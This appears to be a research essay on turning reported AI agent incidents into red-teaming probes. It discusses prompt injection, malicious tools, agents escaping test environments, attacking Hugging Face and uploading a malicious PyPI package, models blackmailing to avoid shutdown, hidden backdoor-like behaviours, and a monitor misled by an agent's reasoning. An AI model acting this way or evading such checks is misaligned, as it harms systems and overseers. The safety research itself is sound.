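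Searcher agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own investigation. It confirmed 168 records unchanged and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Two records contradicted their sources. In one case, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. A generator that retrieved the uncorrected record would have produced a test based on an AI failure that didn't happen.

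Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 qualified for replication because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and rebuilding the incident wouldn't require training a model. The team sorted these 199 by setting and root cause into 38 classes, then used a fixed rule to pick the one or two incidents in each class with the strongest evidence, which gave 56 incidents. It rebuilt 55 of them and then added others from the same classes, for a total of 108 replications of 96 incidents.

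Each replication cost $3.28 on average, including tests on five models. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) used LLM agents to reproduce 428 of 841 publicly listed software vulnerabilities at $2.77 each. That task had a clearer end point, because a working exploit normally keeps working on the same software. An agent under test may delete a database in one session and ask for permission in the next, so ROGUE-AI needs repeated runs and a control.

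### How often current models repeated the harm

Each of the five models ran three times in every version of every replication. These are the harm rates in the incident versions:

| Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| No attacker (48) | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
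| Any attacker (60) | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43) | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious or altered components (13) | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

The rate in the controls was at most 1% in every row. Most controls keep the task and remove only the hazard, so the hazards must have caused nearly all of this harm.

Results for individual replications are less certain. Suppose 3 of 15 incident sessions cause harm and none of 15 control sessions do. If the hazard made no difference, all three harmful sessions would still be incident sessions 11% of the time. The team calls such a result suggestive, and calls a replication supported only if the corresponding probability is below 5% after a correction for running many tests. 32 replications were supported and 23 were suggestive. Two more caused harm but had no control, and none of the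 five models caused harm in another 51.

Even zero harm leaves some room for doubt. With no harmful sessions out of $n$, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2},$$

which is about 20% for 15 sessions and 11% for 30.

The results held up fairly well on repetition. The team chose 15 replications in advance and ran each one 30 more times with GPT-5.6-luna. Every replication that had caused harm before did so again, every harmless one stayed harmless, and none of 600 control sessions caused harm. But the first three sessions of each replication give only a rough rate of harm. A replication about unapproved wiki edits caused harm in one of its first three sessions and in 12 of the 30 later ones.

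### Where the 89% comes from

ROGUE-AI's headline result is that it reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. The five current models reached only 53%:

| How the harm was reproduced | Replications | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one of the five current models | 57 | 53% |
| By an older or weaker model, with no changes | 23 | 74% |
| After the builders revised the replication | 16 | 89% |
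| Not at all | 12 | – |

The older and weaker models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some incidents recurred only with these models. One of them, a \$441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, recurred only with Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the four. These replications confirm that the reported mistakes were possible, but a company that runs the same tests on a current model may never see a failure.

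The revised replications need more caution because the builders kept changing them until a model caused harm or they ran out of permitted changes. Some agents only needed more turns, while others needed a fact about the product, such as that its interface automatically loads an image in the agent's reply and so sends private data to an attacker. The stated rules allowed a revision to restore only details that the report contains, yet the team also writes that reports had left out the product details that 11 replications needed. Eight of those 11 then reproduced. The builders therefore went beyond the reports in these cases, though the details they added may well be true of the products.

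At least some of these results were repeatable. GPT-4.1-mini worked through the incident versions of five revised replications ten times each. It caused harm in at least half of the sessions for each replication, and in none of the 100 control sessions.

### Failures caused by missing context

Seven of the 12 replications that never reproduced the reported incident involved destructive actions or cloud systems. Their reports give the harmful command but little of what came before it, so the builder had to guess which earlier messages or tool outputs had made the command look sensible. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep such messages and outputs for investigators.

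In the other five, the models refused or had no reason to take the step. Three came from evaluations in which an agent had broken out of its test environment, but nothing in the rebuilt task motivated a breakout. The other two were prompt injections, including EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected requests as attacks.

A failed replication is weak evidence that a report is wrong. The agent may have seen something the builder left out of the test, or the original model may have been easier to mislead. The team suggests filling in the missing context in many plausible ways and running each version, but it hasn't tried this.

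Some incidents are too large to rebuild in full. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged messages on a board nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. ROGUE-AI rebuilt only the first step. It gave 70 agents separate workspaces, and half of them lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted. The escape depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test couldn't reproduce.

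### Attacks in demonstrations and accidents in use

The catalogue behind the replications includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products and 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. All but one of the demonstrated attacks involved an adversary, and 76 were prompt injections. Only two of the real-use incidents were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes in real use were a wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient (23 incidents), and unchecked authority (21), where an agent took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm.

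Part of this split follows from how the categories are defined. Researchers who demonstrate an attack are attackers by definition, so the 88 of 89 figure is almost guaranteed. The 62 of 72 figure is more informative, but the catalogue excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and puts ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Accidents clearly make up a large share of reported harm, but whether they are the great majority depends on which cases are counted.

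The team also found that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injections for all five models. With GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, replications with an attacker were slightly more harmful overall than those without one, because malicious components succeeded so often. In malicious-component cases, the user asks the agent to install a tool, and the agent follows the tool's setup instructions. A test set made up only of prompt injections would miss these attacks as well as the harm that occurs without an attacker.

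### The situation matters more than the model

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. The root-cause label explained just 18%, so two incidents with the same label could easily have opposite results.

A generator that retrieves an old incident but copies only its label, such as "wrong target", would lose most of what determines whether the test works. It needs the incident's particular arrangement of files, tools and tasks, which is usually what incident databases describe worst.

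The 2% applies to five fairly recent models. The choice of model still matters, since older and weaker models reproduced another 23 replications. The 75% includes differences between the incidents, but also choices the builders happened to make, such as the wording of the task or the number of files.

One experiment suggests that the choices made in rebuilding an incident affect whether it repeats. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the team's versions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the model tested in both sets. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 incident sessions in the new builds and 11 of 33 in the originals. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of 11 cases, about as often as two coin flips would match.

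Small samples account for some of the disagreement. If an incident has a true harm rate of one in three, three sessions produce no harm with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, and two identical builds would disagree 42% of the time. However, most replications were less borderline, because either all five models caused harm or none did. A single rebuild is therefore usable as a test, but it is weak evidence about the original incident.

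### Shipped products and memorized incidents

The team's agents all ran in one simple program, which might make them more careless than commercial products. To check, the team ran ten of the replications involving destructive actions in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Only one of the ten failures recurred in either product. In that replication, the user's photos and documents are stored in iCloud, and the local disk holds only empty placeholders. Both products copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals in all three sessions. In the Replit replication, both stopped and asked for permission.

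The products did little better than the same two models in the team's program, where GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 30. Results from the simple program therefore don't seem to overstate the danger much for these models. But the check covers only ten destructive-action replications. It doesn't include the malicious components, which had the highest harm rates, or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which caused harm in four of the ten replications in the team's program.

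The training data may also have included these incidents and taught models not to repeat them. When the team showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of 108. Seven of those 12 were supported or suggestive, compared with 48 of the other 96, so recognition made no visible difference. A model could still suspect a test without naming the incident, and recognition may become more common now that the replications are public.

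### From rebuilt incidents to new tests

ROGUE-AI turns real incidents into working tests, which is an important part of what an incident-based generator would need to do. But it keeps each test as close to the report as possible, whereas SMART and KITE use an old bug to suggest a fault for different code. ROGUE-AI also includes 25 adaptive variants, which change the form of an action to get past a particular defence. In one, the agent's data sits at a web address that a blocklist doesn't cover. None of the variants carries an incident over to a new product or task.

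A separate experiment gives some idea of how easily a variant could stop working. For each model, the team took replications in which that model had usually caused harm, then changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the incident version | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
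| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task, unmentioned | 67–100% |
| A safe way to do the task, named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit replication, the strongest note warns that the tests drop the production database. The failure still occurs with a lot of irrelevant text and even with a restated rule, so a generator could probably vary those. It has to be much more careful with anything that makes the consequence obvious. If an LLM adapted the incident to a calendar assistant and explained what would happen to the calendar, the test might produce the failure far less often.

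Reproducing an incident exactly has its own drawback. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's model and tool calls, then replays some of them while running new code for the rest. In one example, a user asks for a trade worth about \$1,000, and a faulty tool sells 1,000 shares for about \$190,000. After a developer adds a limit, the replay checks whether the limit blocks that trade. The method needs a recording, which public reports almost never supply. The evaluation used six invented incidents with simulated model outputs.

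Chawla and Koul then planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools, much as in mutation testing. The replayed incidents caught 51. Of the 141 missed faults, 110 could be caught only with new inputs, because they changed code that the recorded input never reached or didn't alter the tool's decision on that input. None of the missed faults let the recorded unsafe action through, so the replays protected against a repeat of the same incident.

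ROGUE-AI also does not compare its tests with tests written without a real incident. The team could have given the same builders a fixed few-shot prompt and asked them to invent hazards for each setting, then used the same checks and models to measure how many of those tests worked and how varied the failures were. A capable model might have thought of a danger as well known as a shared production database without reading about Replit.

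## Where the comparison with software faults fails

Results from SMART and KITE apply to red-teaming only to the extent that planting a fault resembles writing a probe. The two tasks differ in at least five ways. Testers can work around some of these differences, but others make past incidents less useful for predicting new failures than past bugs are.

### Testing the tests or the system

A mutant tests the test suite, whereas a probe tests the AI system itself, as fuzzing tests a program. Nobody knows beforehand whether the system has the flaw a probe targets, so if the probe causes no failure, the system may be safe or the probe may be weak.

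A closer counterpart of a mutant is a model organism, which is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can measure how often an auditor finds it, which gives the auditor something like a mutation score.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is inventing citations about AI safety, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had shown it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team also trained them not to disclose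 it, using a weaker and a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and an LLM judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the audit 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the flaw |
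|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the auditor perform worse. The models that the team had tried to make more honest often reported flaws they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

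A hint can make a flaw much easier to find. With ordinary chat, the auditor rarely found the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, presumably because it had no reason to pose as one of them. Another tool made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A retrieved incident might give a red-teamer a similar clue about where to look.

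However, the success rate depends heavily on how the team planted the flaw. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned its flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. When the model had learned its flaw from conversations and had the stronger training, the auditor succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Easily found flaws can therefore make an auditing tool look good, just as crude mutants can make a test suite look good.

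Planting a flaw in a model can make the model unrealistic, because the training can damage much else, whereas a software mutant differs from the original program by one small edit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. One model produced no explanation at all when asked to explain its decision, so an auditor would learn nothing from it, but only because the training had broken it.

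When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models by a gentler method, most of the lost quality returned. One tool for reading a model's internal activity also became better at recovering the hidden rule, and it improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that badly made models can mislead researchers about how well an auditing tool works. Researchers can check mutants against the real faults in Defects4J, but they have no similar collection of hundreds of naturally flawed models, each paired with a repaired version.

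Even an artificial flaw can show that a test works. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested attacked. That result alone could mean that the test was too difficult or too obviously fake. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of flawed model, which makes the eight negative results more informative.

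### Tests, judges and state checks

A repaired bug usually comes with tests that reveal it, and these tests can settle whether a mutant behaves like the bug. A reported AI incident has no such tests, so if a probe asks a chatbot for advice, a judge has to decide whether the reply was harmful and whether it was harmful in the same way as the reply in the incident.

The text under review can mislead the judge. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while repeatedly calling them simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic later gave the record to one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model as a judge. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the reasoning had persuaded it. When Anthropic deleted the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same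 actions.

For agents, a state check like ROGUE-AI's avoids much of this problem because it inspects the database instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. But the tester has to decide in advance what to check. For example, a program that counts the records would miss an agent that left them in place and published a copy on the web.

Insults, bad advice and manipulation usually leave nothing in a database to check. Planting known flaws partly solves this problem. In AuditBench, the judge only had to compare the auditor's guesses with a description of the planted flaw, which is much easier than deciding from scratch whether a conversation was harmful. Another partial solution is to compare two models using the same judge. If the judge misses half of each model's failures, the ratio between their failure rates will still be right, although both rates will be too low.

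### Fixed failures and patched wordings

Old bugs are useful partly because programmers keep making the same mistakes. Fixing a confusion of rows and columns in one charting library doesn't prevent the same mistake in another. A published AI failure may not recur in the same form, because developers can train their next models on it and attackers can change any method that stops working.

Attackers may only need to reword an attack to get past some defences. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, defences that looked for particular text in an agent's actions still allowed some harm when the attack used different wording. Asking the user to confirm the action and tracking where the agent's data came from each prevented all the harm for all five models.

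Developers can make the same mistake in training. Suppose a company trains its coding agent on hundreds of versions of the Replit deletion, until the agent never runs a test suite against a live database. The agent may have learned to check what a command will destroy before running it, in which case the company has fixed the failure. Or it may have learned only to be careful with test suites, and could still empty a customer's mailbox while tidying an email system. A probe that closely copies the Replit incident would give the same result in both cases.

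Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report an experiment that separates the two. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in charge of tasks at fictional companies, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team later tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The last column averages the results of three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

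| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the tests, in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

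The last two methods did equally well on these tests. The team also ran a separate automated audit that used other situations. In that audit, training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained to give advice did best. The near-copies had mostly taught the model to pass the published tests. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it keeps the tests from revealing the problem without doing much to solve it.

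Anthropic's released models fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmails anyone in the tests themselves. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't train on near-copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Near-copies are sometimes the right choice. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. But a developer who reads an incident report may not know whether the fault is narrow. A model might delete a database because of a quirk in how it handles test suites, or because it generally acts before checking.

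It is also uncertain how far broader training generalises. The same team trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents looked nothing like the tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. Training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI affected the model in situations like those in the documents, but made no detectable difference in tests of agents. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results could be right.

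To tell whether a developer has fixed the underlying mistake or only patched the published example, a tester needs three kinds of prompt: a close copy of the published incident, the same situation in other words, and the same mistake in another kind of product. If only the close copy stops working, the developer has probably just patched the example. A generator like KITE, which retrieves the mechanism of a failure and applies it elsewhere, is therefore more useful here than one that produces variations on a well-known incident.

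All five current models repeated some of the reported mistakes in ROGUE-AI's replications, so developers haven't trained away every published failure, even in its original form. In 51 replications, none of the five caused harm, but the results can't show whether developers fixed the failure, patched it, or did neither and the replication left out something important.

### Models that recognise a test

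A Java method normally runs the same way in a test as in real use, but a language model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A realistic probe therefore has to contain the right hazard and also look like ordinary use.

In tests of Muse Spark, a model that Meta released in 2026, the outside testing group Apollo Research found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. Meta then used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for any suspicion that it was in a test of its alignment. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the rate averaged 17.6% on public tests but only 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly:

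| Test | Public | Responses showing suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | yes | 35.8% |
| ImpossibleBench | yes | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench | yes | 8.5% |
| IHEval | yes | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | no | 2.2% |
| Sycophancy | no | 0.2% |

Two versions of DeceptionBench account for much of the difference. Without them, the public average falls to 8.6%, which is still well above the rate on any internal test in Meta's results. Meta offers two possible explanations: the model may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may simply have been more realistic. Both could affect incident-based probes. A famous incident is likely to be in the training data, and an LLM's version of it may look artificial. (Models rarely identified the incidents behind ROGUE-AI's replications, so the first problem may be small for now.)

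Suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does. On three tests, Muse Spark scored significantly better in responses with suspicion than in those without it. AbstentionBench, for example, checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer. Muse Spark did so correctly in 82% of suspicious responses and 57% of the others. But suspicious responses were 8.5% of the total, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by only about two points.

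Suspicion may not have caused the difference. Another of the three tests involves asking about an image that isn't there. A model that notices the image is missing will probably answer correctly, and noticing may also make it suspect a trick. There is also an error in the other direction, because the classifier misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

#### Tests made from real conversations

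One solution is to start from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. A program removes identifying details, picks conversations at random and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team runs the same checks on real replies to test its predictions.

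To measure how recognisable these tests are, the team asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Traditional tests often had obvious features, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

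The same study also tested OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and the result is more worrying for anyone who builds probes from past failures. There were 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as well as a coin flip, while randomly chosen conversations did so in 12.

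One possible reason is that such prompts are collected because an earlier model failed on them. Suppose an old model and a new one both fail at random on one conversation in 1,000. A developer runs the old model on a million conversations, collects the 1,000 or so failures and tries the new model on them. The new model will fail on about one, so it looks almost perfect even though it is exactly as likely to fail as the old one. Real failures are less random than this, but an incident database also consists of cases chosen because something went wrong.

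The comparison is small and covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. It is also a little unfair, because developers use challenging prompts mainly to stress-test a model, and a prompt can be very good at exposing a weakness but useless for estimating how often that weakness will matter.

For GPT-5.4, predictions from simulated conversations were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though they did better for the rates that changed most. The largest error was for a behaviour that the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors apparently arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's working environment accurately.

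This is a serious problem for agents, whose behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, an LLM imitated the tools' responses, and another model tried to pick the real session from a pair. It picked the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. Few outside testers have that kind of access.

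Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations either. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores whether public data can take their place. In the main study, Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. The WildChat predictions are probably still useful to an independent tester.

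#### When a model wrongly thinks it is in a test

Evaluation awareness usually worries people because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. The incidents that Anthropic assessed show the opposite danger. Four Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice system and find hidden text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

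In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described this as a simulation. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs one at a time.

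Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models were discounting evidence that would have required them to stop. When it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

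Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was a permitted target because it had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. Anthropic replayed this incident with one detail changed at a time:

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
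| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A generator that had only the July explanation might have written probes with stronger and weaker signs that the scenario was real. Those signs hardly mattered for Opus 4.7, and the probes would not have varied permission, which did matter.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake, so these runs can't show whether it would have stopped if the systems had been real. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm.

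In Meta's tests, models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested, but in Anthropic's they behaved worse. A tester who finds that a model has recognised a probe therefore can't assume that the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

A full record of a real incident offers a way round this, because the signs that the situation is real are genuine. Anthropic gave other models the transcripts up to a point just before the harm and let them take the next step. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But in a transcript from another of the four incidents, Opus 5 almost never held back. The method tests only one step, and the earlier actions in the transcript were another model's. It also needs detailed logs, which incident databases almost never contain.

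### Failures that no record contains

A Java method today can go wrong in most of the ways it could ten years ago, although programmers do invent new mistakes. AI systems have changed much faster. A chatbot that only writes text can't delete a database, so no record of chatbot failures would have included a case like Replit's.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about safety benchmarks, which measure known kinds of harm. When Microsoft's red team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive, it started from that ability instead of a past incident. The team got a model to play a scammer and connected it to speech recognition and text-to-speech software, creating an automated system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

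Some failures will appear only after release, when people put a model to its full range of uses, as Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. OpenAI's simulated conversations can find some of them earlier. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later showed that their method would have revealed it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

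Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of a million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A larger sample of old conversations would help, but it wouldn't show how a model misuses a tool that didn't exist when those conversations took place.

People can also look for new failures by imagining them. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented plausible situations for AI agents, ran them on models from several companies and read the transcripts. Anthropic had by then made good progress on the original blackmail tests, but the researchers still found other kinds of failure, including secret changes to code and help with concealing fraud. Because they were deliberately looking for failures, their results are weak evidence of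 how common such failures are.

Old records may still be more useful than this suggests, because a failure that looks new can have familiar parts. Anthropic does not regard its cybersecurity incidents as a new kind of misbehaviour. The tendency to make excuses and the willingness to take reckless steps were both already on record. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched through running programs for users' passwords.

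Anthropic's tests before release nevertheless "did not anticipate" the incidents. No test had combined an exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. A generator with access to the earlier records could have retrieved examples of the excuses and the recklessness, but it would have had to create that combination itself.

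## Building and testing an incident-based prompt generator

Kumar and colleagues use records from the Agent Incident Registry as starting points for generated attack scenarios, but they give no evidence yet that the records improve the scenarios. A more complete generator could store the mechanism behind each incident, match it to a new product, write variants, check each variant against a control and discard duplicates. Nobody has built such a generator or tested whether it would need real incidents.

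### Old trouble reports at Ericsson

Retrieving past failures can already help human testers. Ericsson's MINI-LINK equipment connects mobile phone masts to the rest of the network by microwave radio. Some of its testing is exploratory, in which engineers decide what to try next as they go, and much of the knowledge they need is held by experienced colleagues. *An AI Agent for Exploratory Testing Guidance Using Historical Fault Data* (Yan and Hu, 2026) describes an assistant that searches 4,218 old trouble reports and the product manuals. An engineer can ask what tends to go wrong after a software upgrade and get an answer that cites specific reports.

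Eleven experts compared the new assistant's answers with those of two other systems, without knowing which system wrote each answer. One was Ericsson's general AI assistant, and the other was Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside the new assistant, without access to the reports or manuals. The table shows how often the experts preferred each system.

| Kind of question | Votes | New assistant | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | General assistant |
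|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault | 28 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Explaining a feature | 51 | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Trick questions | 15 | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| Planning tests | 81 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| All | 175 | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The new assistant's lead was smallest on test planning, the task closest to writing probes. A capable model can apparently produce a decent test plan from general knowledge. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the trouble reports from the effects of the manuals, a glossary of 692 technical terms and a carefully written prompt. The experts chose the answers they found most useful, so the votes don't measure whether the assistant helps anyone find more faults.

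A smaller experiment offers some evidence on how to store incidents. Yan and Hu grouped 1,999 confirmed reports into 34 fault patterns, and an LLM summarised each pattern's mechanism, triggers and possible tests. Two experts then compared answers written with and without these summaries. They preferred the answers written with summaries in 20 of 44 votes, and agreed on only 11 of 21 questions. Their comments suggest that summaries helped when several features interacted to cause a fault, while single reports were better for questions about particular hardware.

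The summaries were also harder to find. Mean reciprocal rank scores each search 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, then averages the scores. The assistant's search scored 0.89 for single reports and 0.45 for summaries, probably because engineers describe symptoms while the summaries use more abstract language. A generator that stores mechanisms should therefore keep the original reports too, and describe new products in the same terms as the mechanisms.

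### Storing an incident as a mechanism

The iCloud deletion that ROGUE-AI rebuilt is a good incident to follow through the steps. It had no attacker, and both commercial coding agents repeated it. The original agent was Cowork, an Anthropic product that works on a user's files. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Move files to a new folder |
| Hazard | The local files are empty placeholders for files stored in the cloud |
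| Authority | The agent can delete files without asking |
| Missing check | Nothing confirms that the copies contain the data before the originals go |
| Harm | The user loses the files |

The fields resemble the claim that ROGUE-AI extracts from a report, but authority and the missing check have their own rows because they help determine where else the failure could happen. For example, an agent that can't delete anything can't repeat this failure, even if it does similar work.

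These are also two of the hardest fields to fill. Kumar and colleagues report that too few of their sources cover an agent's authority for that field to be usable, and details of safeguards are also usually missing. Someone would have to search company investigations and users' own accounts for these details, and mark whatever is still missing as unknown. If an LLM filled the gaps with plausible guesses, the generator would treat them as facts about the incident.

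### Matching it to a new product

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that manages its email. A search by topic would probably find an incident in which an assistant called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes the deletions to a long inbox. OpenClaw had shortened its record of the conversation to save space and lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions.

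That incident is worth testing, but a topic search would almost certainly miss the iCloud one, which has nothing to do with email. The generator should instead start with the mechanism, as Wang, Li and Zhi did for software faults with KITE. An LLM would describe what the email assistant can do, what it can see and what happens before it deletes something. The iCloud record then matches if three things are true:

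- the assistant can copy and delete messages;
- a message can look complete while part of it is stored elsewhere;
- nothing checks the copy before the deletion.

Email often meets the second condition, because some mail programs download a message's text but leave its attachments on the server until someone opens them. Topic would matter only when choosing among incidents whose conditions the product meets.

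### Writing the probe and its control

In one possible probe, the user asks the assistant to export last year's messages to an archive file, check that the number of messages is right, and then delete them from the server. The mail program has downloaded only the text of the messages, so the archive contains all 4,812 but none of their attachments. Because the count is correct, the assistant deletes the originals along with the attachments.

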